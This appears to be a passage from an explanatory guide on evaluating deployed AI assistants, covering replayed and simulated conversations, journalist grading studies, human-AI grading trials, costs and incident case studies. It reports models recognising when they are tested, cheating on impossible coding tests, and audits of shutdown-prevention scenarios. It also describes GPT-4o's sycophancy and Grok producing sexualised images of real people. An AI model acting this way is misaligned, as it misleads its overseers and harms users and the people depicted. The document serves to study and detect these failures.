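Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The ordinary tests included coding tasks, a mathematics exam and scenarios designed to elicit deception. The model's reasoning suggested that it recognised the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it misclassified as tests mostly involved schoolwork or users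 exploring the model's abilities.

GPT-5.2 might recognise a test when asked but not think about it while working, so the team also had a model read its reasoning. In 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of scenarios that tested its honesty and good conduct, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 per cent of live traffic. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 62 to 76 per cent of those scenarios and 0.12 per cent of live conversations. The rates in simulated conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of the live rates.

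This is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 could not distinguish replayed chats from real ones, but the test favoured the method because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the change of style.

Simulating agents is harder because their work depends on tools. One coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model was then given the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and was asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending in 11.6 per cent of pairs.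 This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the same as guessing, once the tool simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

Few builders have resources like these. Alcobaça and colleagues also use fake versions of any tool that changes something at Nubank, and can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. Their tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading the model's tool requests. They use simulation to screen out bad versions and decide whether to deploy based on results with real customers, which seems sensible for a company that cannot copy its whole back end.

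Automated tests are much easier to tell apart from real use when the tester invents the scenario from nothing. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied Petri, a program that writes a test scenario and plays the user and the tools. In five scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug without editing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. A judge compared each audit with real coding sessions and picked the audit as the more realistic in 4.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 32.8 per cent when Petri could borrow real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

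The added realism did not significantly change how often the model cheated. This could mean that recognising a test matters less than people fear, at least for this model and this kind of cheating. But the study ran only 50 audits in each condition, so it could easily have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, being tested.

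For some subjects, real prompts and tools barely help an audit fool the judge. In a scenario where the model learned it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, audits that used them fooled the judge almost 0 per cent of the time. A more detailed and plausible story raised this to 15 per cent, and adding the real prompts and tools to that story raised it only to 19.3 per cent.

When Kissane and colleagues gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of real conversations, it tended to choose the ones with harmful requests as the tests. The model seems to treat harmful requests as a sign of a test. If so, a low realism score for a test about violence may partly reflect its subject, and a model may sometimes mistake a real user in trouble for a test.

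The 32.8 and 49.5 per cent figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI simulated only the endings of real conversations, while Petri wrote its conversations from the start. OpenAI's team also tuned its tool simulator over eight rounds against the model used to detect it. Kissane and colleagues compared their audits with only 25 to 30 real transcripts, and all 25 coding sessions in the main set came from one researcher's own work. Their attempts to make ordinary chat audits more realistic failed.

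### Journalists grading live assistants

Outsiders usually cannot replay a company's conversations, but they can use its product and read the responses. One of the largest human evaluations of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

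The organisers collected questions that people had searched for, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and chose the 30 on which the most broadcasters had published something, regardless of difficulty. Staff put each question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in a new chat. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, added editorial comment, and context. A problem counted as significant if, for instance, it could materially mislead a reader.

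The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and at least a minor one in 81 per cent. Sourcing was the most common cause of significant problems, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent.

The 45 per cent average weights each assistant equally, however many people use it. Gemini had significant problems, mostly with sourcing, in 76 per cent of its answers, while the other three had significant problems in 30 to 37 per cent. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 per cent.

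The share of answers with significant problems also depends on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, it ranged from 9 per cent, for how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, to 48 per cent, for whether Trump was starting a trade war. Each question had about 90 answers, so the 2,709 answers carry much less information than the same number of answers to different questions. If answers to the same question are even slightly correlated (ρ = 0.05 in the earlier formula for repeated turns), they carry only about as much information as 500 independent answers.

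The journalists had written and video instructions with worked examples, and each broadcaster's team checked every significant problem they reported. These checks should have removed many false alarms, but there was no comparable check on answers that a journalist wrongly passed. The study's description of its methods includes no measure of how often two journalists would have agreed. The earlier studies of clinicians suggest that disagreement between journalists could matter a lot for criteria like "sufficient context".

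The graders also had a stake in the result, since they worked for publishers whose material the assistants use, and the EBU is pressing AI companies and regulators for change. Hiding the assistants' names reduces bias in the comparison between them, but not in the overall failure rate. But a station's own journalists are among the people best placed to notice when an assistant presents one of the station's satirical programmes as news, as happened with Radio France.

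Journalists also described the problems in a free-text field on the form. The companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists types of error from the evaluation, including false claims about whether a source is available, an over-confident tone and answers that change too readily with the wording of the question. A developer could use an automated judge to look for the errors on such a list in far more answers than 271 journalists could read.

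### What the news study can't say about real users

The 30 questions came from real searches, but they are not a random sample of what people ask chatbots. Staff put a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible" in front of each question, which few ordinary users would do. This let the broadcasters see how assistants handled their material, but it may also have led the assistants to cite sources they didn't have. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the study, so an ordinary user asking the same questions afterward might have got answers based on different material.

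Each chat in the study also ended after one answer. A Reuters Institute survey found in 2026 that asking follow-up questions was the most common news use of chatbots, at 42 per cent, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. A follow-up may expose an error or build on it, and the study's single-answer chats provide no evidence of which happens more often.

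For these reasons, the 45 per cent can't be compared with OpenAI's rates. Journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20 per cent of news answers, while OpenAI's judges found fabricated facts in 0.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's turns. The models, questions, judges and definitions all differed. For example, an earthquake death toll that a model got wrong without fabricating it counts in the first figure but not in the second. The two figures don't contradict each other, and neither gives the share of all ChatGPT news answers that are wrong.

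Comparisons over time are also uncertain. In an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, 51 per cent of answers had significant problems. In the BBC's own part of the later study, the figure was 37 per cent. The assistants may well have improved, but the organisers had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer were about breaking news, which is hard for assistants. The BBC's part also had at most 120 answers to the core questions, plus some to questions of its own.

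Human grading on this scale is slow compared with how often the products change. The broadcasters collected answers in May and June 2025 and published the results in October, by which time ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that the method relies too much on human reviewers to serve as a regular benchmark without further development. No repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

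Other outside tests from 2026 used deliberately difficult inputs. NPR and the rating company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. Reporters Without Borders asked assistants outright for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied summaries and links, while Meta AI consistently refused (Playtech, *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată*). Neither test shows how often users make such requests.

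### Who has access to what

Deployment simulation needs recent conversations, the unreleased model and, for some categories, the model's reasoning, and only the developer has all three. To test how much worse an outsider's simulation would be, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

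Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. They identified the better of two models 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but it is not reliable for ranking two similar models. It may also work less well for other companies' products because it consists of ChatGPT conversations.

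Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge seemed to increase the error less. On the honesty and misalignment categories, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is an average, though, and calculator hacking in particular is hard to spot from the chat alone.

| Who is evaluating | Conversations | Model's reasoning | Live rates to check against | Before release? |
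|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI | Recent ones, from users who allow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company that rents a model, such as the shop | Its own customers' | Depends on the provider | For its own product | For its own changes |
| Auditor with public chat data | Older ones, from other products or models | Usually not | No | Only if given the model |
| Outside graders, such as the broadcasters | Answers to their own questions | No | No | No |

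The fourth column is the hardest for outsiders to fill in. Williams and colleagues know that WildChat forecasts are off by a factor of 2.44 only because OpenAI could compare them with its private live rates. An auditor who used WildChat to forecast another company's failure rates could not check the forecast unless that company published its actual rates.

The shop is better placed than most outside auditors. It has its customers' conversations, knows its refund rules, and can check its payment records to see whether it paid a refund. It can't see the provider's other traffic, but it doesn't need to because it is only concerned with its own customers.

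## Trials of people and AI grading together, and what they cost

The shop can have people and a model share the work of grading its customers' conversations. The model can point out possible faults to a human grader. It can also grade the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to people, or apply categories that people wrote after reading a first batch. In most trials of these arrangements, the researchers fixed the outputs beforehand and varied only the grading.

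### Critics that point out faults

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested the first arrangement at OpenAI on Python code written by ChatGPT. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to comment on faults in the code. To know which bugs the code contained, they paid contractors to add subtle ones and check that an AI critic missed each at least once in three tries. Other contractors then reviewed the code, some unaided and some starting from CriticGPT's comments. The researchers compared both groups with CriticGPT alone.

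The critic caught far more of the added bugs than unaided contractors did, even though the contractors had chosen bugs that critics tended to miss. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, so haste probably doesn't explain the difference. McAleese and colleagues mainly blame short reviews, then gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular software libraries.

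The critic also raised more false alarms (invented bugs and trivial complaints) than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than unaided contractors, but no more thorough than the critic's own. They reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they probably helped mainly by removing false alarms.

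In a second test, which was closer to an audit, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a grader had already rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and marked it down substantially in 24 per cent of cases. Contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique did so in only 6 per cent of cases.

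The critic may have flagged worse answers, or its critiques may have led people to mark down acceptable ones. People could have re-rated the flagged answers without seeing the critiques to separate the two effects. Even if every mark-down was deserved, about three-quarters of the critic's flags did not reveal a serious problem.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

A model that grades most outputs alone saves more human time than a critic does, provided there is a way to identify its doubtful verdicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the Gemini model's answers. Their AI rater searched the web and judged 50 times whether each sentence was accurate. Its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that matched the most common one. About five or six crowd workers also rated each sentence.

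The AI rater was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the crowd's majority vote 80.6 per cent. But the crowd was more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, getting 71.3 per cent right to the AI's 60.5 per cent. Using the crowd's verdict on just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. At the crowd's average speed, those ratings would take about 61 hours and remove about 30 errors, or about two hours of work for each error removed.

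Most of the remaining errors were in the other 1,638 sentences, which the AI graded confidently and nobody checked. It got about 125 of them wrong. Even if people had graded the 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5 per cent. So for an application with rare failures, sending doubtful cases to people doesn't replace auditing the outputs that the AI judge confidently passes.

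When people could see the web pages and quotations the AI had found, accuracy with routing rose to 91.3 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the researchers drew on the same pool of workers again some time later. In a third wave of the study, routing with unassisted workers reached 90.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these sentences, so it will probably do slightly worse on new ones.

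In *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Slack, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI say that models could reliably grade about 20 per cent of inputs, with 86 per cent agreement with people overall. The 20 per cent figure is often quoted, but Scale AI sells data labelling and evaluation, and the graders were old models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which had to choose the better of two answers.

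The share of human annotation time needed also varied a lot within Scale AI's own tests. In one comparison, reaching about 90 per cent agreement took about 65 per cent of the full annotation time. When one model's answers were clearly better than the other's, about 10 per cent of the full time was enough for nearly full agreement. The results section and the conclusion attribute the 65 per cent figure to different comparisons, so it's best to treat these figures as rough.

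TikTok has published newer figures from a working system. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reduced human labelling by 27 per cent for sexually suggestive videos, 52 per cent for clickbait and 85 per cent for misleading promotions, with quality equal to that of human labelling. These are also a company's own figures, and the wide range suggests that no single percentage will apply to a new product.

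In tests on sexually suggestive videos, TikTok's best model arrangement caught 75 per cent of violations, and 88.5 per cent of its flags were correct. However, about half of the test videos were violations. If only a tenth were, as in the training data for one of its models, about 47 per cent of the flags would be correct.

TikTok's savings in money are smaller than its savings in labour because the models also cost money. A commercial model cost 34 to 51 per cent as much per video as a human label, and a model run on TikTok's own computers cost about 7 per cent as much. With commercial models, the reported cost saving on sexually suggestive videos was 13 to 18 per cent.

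That saving appears to count the model's fee only for the videos that people no longer label. If the same commercial model also had to read every video to decide which ones to pass on, its fees would exceed the 27 per cent saved on labour. Using a cheaper model for the sorting would avoid this problem. A builder estimating savings should include the judge's fee for every output it reads.

### Deciding when to trust a judge's confidence

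The cut-off needs testing too. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) set a target of 85 per cent agreement with people. It reports that a simple rule, which accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever its stated confidence was at least 85 per cent, never reached the target on two of the datasets. A confidence estimate learned from data did much better.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested routing between two models, with no people involved. JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a verdict and probabilities, sent uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV sent 31 per cent, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41 per cent as much. On two new sets of harder questions, JEV had to send 74 per cent to match GPT-6 Astra, and the combination cost only a quarter less.

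The researchers set the cut-off using about 100 labelled examples. If they picked the value that looked best, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was about 45 per cent. Allowing for sampling error reduced it to about 5 per cent. Most builders can afford a hundred labels, but they would need many more if only a few outputs in a thousand were failures.

A judge's confidence was less useful when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. On long prose without a reference text, every language model judge that Li and colleagues tested was still confident when its accuracy was close to chance. A judge could therefore confidently pass a polished reply that misstates the refund policy, and no person would see it.

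### Whether people copy the AI's label

Sharing the judging between people and AI works only if people correct the AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help on the doubtful sentences, each with a separate group of workers. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided workers on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but significantly worse on those it had got wrong. Overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

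Showing workers only search results and quoted evidence improved their accuracy when the AI was right (79.3 per cent, against 71.3 unaided) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. It was the only one of the nine forms of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, and with that many tried, one modest success could be partly luck. The benefit disappeared once workers had more practice. By then, showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

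The effect can be very large when the task has no clear answer key. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers label quotations from community discussions by theme, with five people to each quotation. Without suggestions, the majority agreed with 40 per cent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels first, their majority agreed with 81 to 87 per cent. Workers who saw the suggestions also took longer, 66 to 79 seconds per quotation instead of 54, partly because they had to rate the suggestions.

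Another group saw suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1, and also moved strongly towards those. The two models often disagreed, so the two groups can't both simply have been moving towards the right answers. Some workers may still have accepted a label because it helped them notice something they would have missed.

Copying also distorts the numbers a builder would report. When Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Unaided workers found one theme in 4 of the 200 quotations, while assisted workers found it in 19. If the shop's graders labelled a calibration set after seeing the model's suggestions, any correction based on that set would be too small.

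*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they reported. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Many grading forms ask for an explanation only when the grader overrules the AI judge, which makes agreeing less work. Asking for an explanation either way would remove the incentive to agree, but grading would take longer.

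There is less direct evidence on hiding the AI's label until a person has judged. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which having people decide before seeing the AI's advice could reduce over-reliance. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what text implies about its speaker, used this order as a precaution but did not compare it with showing the label first. The model's labels were still useful afterwards because they revealed some examples that people had overlooked.

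A builder can collect both independent and AI-assisted verdicts by having graders record an answer before they see the AI judge's label, then letting them change it. If the form saves both answers, the first can go into the calibration set and the final one can be used to list failures to fix.

### Writing the categories after reading the outputs

Someone also has to decide what the judge should look for, and people's standards change as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners who used language models in their work. Their task was to check how well a model had extracted names from 100 tweets. A tool suggested grading criteria, wrote several automated checks for each, and kept the checks that best matched the person's own grades.

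Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they can't work out those criteria without grading some outputs. One participant, who had started by writing criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before doing so.

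The study was small, had no comparison group, and didn't count how many failures a fixed rubric would have missed. It is good evidence that standards shift, but not that they improve. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After they saw how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the extracted names be proper nouns. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of how much these changes just reflect the particular outputs people saw.

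Adding a category and relaxing one therefore need different treatment. A grader at the shop who notices the assistant pressuring customers to accept store credit has found something new, but one who has read 30 conversations in which the assistant paid before it finished checking identity may start to accept that as normal. The shop could let graders add categories freely but require the person responsible for the policy to approve any relaxation. After either change, graders would have to recheck the earlier outputs.

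Practitioners also warn against leaving the categories to a model. hamel.dev's *Q* (2025), a page of advice for developers, recommends reading and taking notes on 30 to 50 complete records before a model groups the notes. Otherwise the model might file complaints about "lag" under general performance problems, and the team would overlook a recurring problem with slow replies. It might also put "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" in one category, although they need different fixes. These are illustrations, not measured results, but a team can easily check for such errors by reading a few outputs from each category.

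A first batch of this size will probably reveal only common failures. Fifty random records have a 64 per cent chance of including a failure that affects 2 per cent of outputs, but only about a 10 per cent chance of including one that affects 1 in 500. People therefore need to keep reading new samples and adding categories after the AI judge is in use.

The way a rubric is written also affects how many violations a model catches. When Chen and colleagues at TikTok gave a model their full guidelines on sexually suggestive content, it caught 22 per cent of violations. When they split the guidelines into 17 narrower rules and asked about each one separately, it caught 47.5 per cent. Adding examples of past decisions raised this to 65 per cent. Over these changes, precision fell from 96.5 to 89 per cent, so people would have had more false alarms to read. A builder can get much better results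 from the same model by spending longer on the rubric, but the cost of grading should include that time.

### Published times and prices

Experts often need less time than expected when they only have to compare answers. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) had 411 finance professionals write 3,853 critiques of answers to 520 questions, with each critique taking roughly three to five minutes. At about seven critiques per question, each question still took 22 to 37 minutes of expert time.

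| Who grades, and what | Cost per item | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals comparing three answers (*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*) | About 3–5 minutes | 2026 |
| Contractors reviewing code (McAleese and colleagues) | About 50 minutes | 2024 |
| Crowd workers checking a sentence unaided (Jain and colleagues) | 2.4 minutes | 2025 |
| Crowd workers checking harder sentences with AI evidence (Jain and colleagues) | 4.1 minutes | 2025 |
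| Crowd workers labelling a quotation by theme (Schroeder and colleagues) | 54 seconds | 2025 |
| JEV (Li and colleagues) | $0.00004 | September 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (Li and colleagues) | $0.0004 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Li and colleagues) | $0.012 | September 2026 |
| Models labelling a video (Chen and colleagues, TikTok) | 7–51% of the price of a human label | 2026 |

At $20 an hour, 2.4 minutes of a crowd worker's time would cost 80 cents, about 66 times GPT-6 Astra's fee for a judgment. But Li and colleagues measured fees on benchmark items, and a long conversation with many tool calls would cost more to judge. The price gap can also be much narrower for video, as in TikTok's figures.

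### Cost per confirmed failure

The price of a label is a poor guide to the cost of finding a failure, because people also spend time on false alarms and on the rubric. The next table uses the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, with failure rates of 0.1 and 2 per cent. Every input except the judge's fee is an assumption.

- Human graders cost $40 an hour, take three minutes per output and make no mistakes.
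- The judge catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable outputs, except in the last row, where it wrongly flags 10 per cent.
- The judge costs $12.18 per 1,000 outputs, the fee Li and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra.
- Writing the rubric takes 20 hours, including reading a first batch.
- To check the rubric, a second person regrades 100 outputs if people work alone (5 hours). If there is a judge, people label 500 outputs to test it (25 hours), and failures found in that test don't count towards the total.

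| Arrangement | Human hours at 0.1% | Failures confirmed at 0.1% | Cost per failure at 0.1% | Cost per failure at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read 5,000 random outputs | 275 | 5 | $2,200 | $110 |
| Judge grades everything, people read every flag | 149 | 90 | $80 | $6 |
| The same, and people audit 3,000 passed outputs | 299 | 90 | $146 | $9 |
| People read every flag from a judge with 10% false alarms | 549 | 90 | $258 | $15 |

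When failures are rare, using the judge cuts the cost per failure by a factor of about 27. Most of the remaining cost is for work done by people. In the second row, where the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the total is about $7,200. Reading false alarms accounts for 56 per cent of that, writing and checking the rubric for 25 per cent, and the judge's fee for 17 per cent. Reading the real failures costs only $180.

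A cheaper judge can therefore cost more overall. Switching to GPT-4.1 mini would save about $1,180 in fees. But if it caught as many failures and wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent more of the acceptable outputs, paying people to read the extra flags would cost more than the switch saved.

Expert graders at $120 an hour would raise the cost of finding each rare failure to about $213 with the judge and $6,600 without it. Some applications need expert graders despite the cost. In Scale AI's tests with malware requests, for example, red teamers said that 59 per cent of the successful attacks by non-specialists needed an expert to assess the harm fully.

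The judge's advantage also depends on the number of outputs. A builder with only 500 would gain nothing, because people would have to label all of them to test the judge. When failures are rare, even 500 labels may be too few for that test.

The table counts failures, but a builder usually wants to find the faults that cause them. If the judge's 90 confirmed failures all came from three faults, each fault would have cost about $2,400 to find. The five failures in the random sample might have come from five different faults, which would have cost $2,200 each to find.

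## Failures that one method missed and another caught

A builder choosing between these arrangements also needs to know which failures each tends to miss. Published accounts of incidents offer some clues, though in two of the four cases below the main account comes from the company whose product failed.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

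OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release. It ran the model on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In-house experts talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, and the company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

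The model generally did well on the fixed tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the favourable numbers against a few experts' impressions and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

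The software developer Simon Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, although the A/B test also relied on people, so this wasn't simply a case of people catching what machines had missed. The users in the A/B test supplied real inputs but didn't grade replies against a standard. A thumbs-up means that someone liked a reply, and people often like replies that agree with them.

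The trial was also poorly suited to exposing sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the new model was better. A model trained to earn approval will probably get better ratings even if its answers have not improved.

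OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but none of the checks the company lists had people grade a random sample of the trial conversations against it. If only 1 per cent of replies had been clearly sycophantic, a random sample of 300 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Graders might still have passed it, because one overly warm reply is easy to excuse. They would probably have noticed more by comparing the old and new models' replies to the same messages. But even this could miss problems that build up over many conversations. OpenAI said in its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

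After the release, OpenAI's staff monitored early usage and user feedback for two days and saw a problem by Sunday. That night they changed the model's system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so live use produced far more evidence than the trial, but it also exposed users to the model's faults.

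OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good. The tests should help if the same fault returns. The commitment could catch new faults, but it could also block good updates if experts often have doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often its experts had similar doubts about the others.

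### The voice that nobody asked for

In 2024, red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features caught the model imitating a user's voice. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI had asked them to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and attack its safeguards. In one phase, 65 red teamers talked to near-final versions of the model through the iPhone app, much as customers would.

In the example OpenAI published, GPT-4o shouted "No!" and continued in a voice that resembled the red teamer's. According to DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks*, nobody was trying to trick the model, and background noise in the recording seems to have caused this. OpenAI described such cases as rare.

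The fault was in the sound, so neither an automated judge nor a human grader could have caught it from the transcript alone. If noise was the cause, an automated tester that sent only clean recordings might never have triggered it. The open brief helped people find it, and so did letting them use the real product and listen to it.

Ahmad and colleagues explain that after a finding like this, a company must decide whether an existing policy covers it and, if not, whether to write one. Voice imitation could help fraudsters, but OpenAI also wanted the assistant to keep to its preset voices in ordinary use, a simpler rule that a program can check. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*, OpenAI limited the model to voices it had created with professional actors and built a classifier that blocks output in any other voice. People couldn't do this checking because the app plays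 speech while the model is still generating it.

*论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a Chinese-language guide to the system card, gives the classifier's sensitivity as 1.0 and its precision as 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. If half of the English test clips contained a wrong voice, the classifier also flagged about 4 per cent of the normal ones. A filter with that error rate would interrupt normal speech, so a builder would want to measure false alarms on ordinary conversations before switching it on.

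In both GPT-4o cases, people noticed something that no existing test covered, but OpenAI acted on only one of the findings before release. One likely reason is that anyone can play a recording of the wrong voice and hear the problem, whereas a feeling that a model is slightly off is hard to convey. Testers can make such a feeling more useful by saving the replies that caused it.

### Counting sexualised images from Grok

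In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, and women whose pictures it had altered complained. People knew from this that the failure existed, but not how common it was. X and xAI didn't respond to the New York Times' request for comment, and outside counts can't establish what xAI's own tests had missed.

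Three groups used AI models to help estimate the scale of Grok's sexualized images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, used a small Gemini model to classify 20,000 images on five questions, such as whether each showed someone in minimal attire. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes the New York Times' analysis of 525,000 images. The Times used one model to find images containing women and another to classify whether those images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

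| Group | Images classified | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000, at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |

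The Times applied its share to the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days and estimated 1.8 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled this up to about 3 million over 11 days.

Sampling error can't explain the gap. A random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points here, or 30,000 images either way. The Times classified 26 times as many images, but Conger and colleagues don't say how it selected them, so the larger number doesn't make its estimate more reliable. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The Times counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative, while CCDH also counted men and children.

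These counts don't measure how many people Grok harmed, either. CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or prompts, or determined consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The counts could therefore include images of people who asked to see themselves in a swimsuit. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of a smaller sample of about 500 posts, collected by a doctoral researcher in Dublin, were requests for nonconsensual images. That sample measures harm more directly, but its share of nonconsensual requests can't be applied to all of Grok's images.

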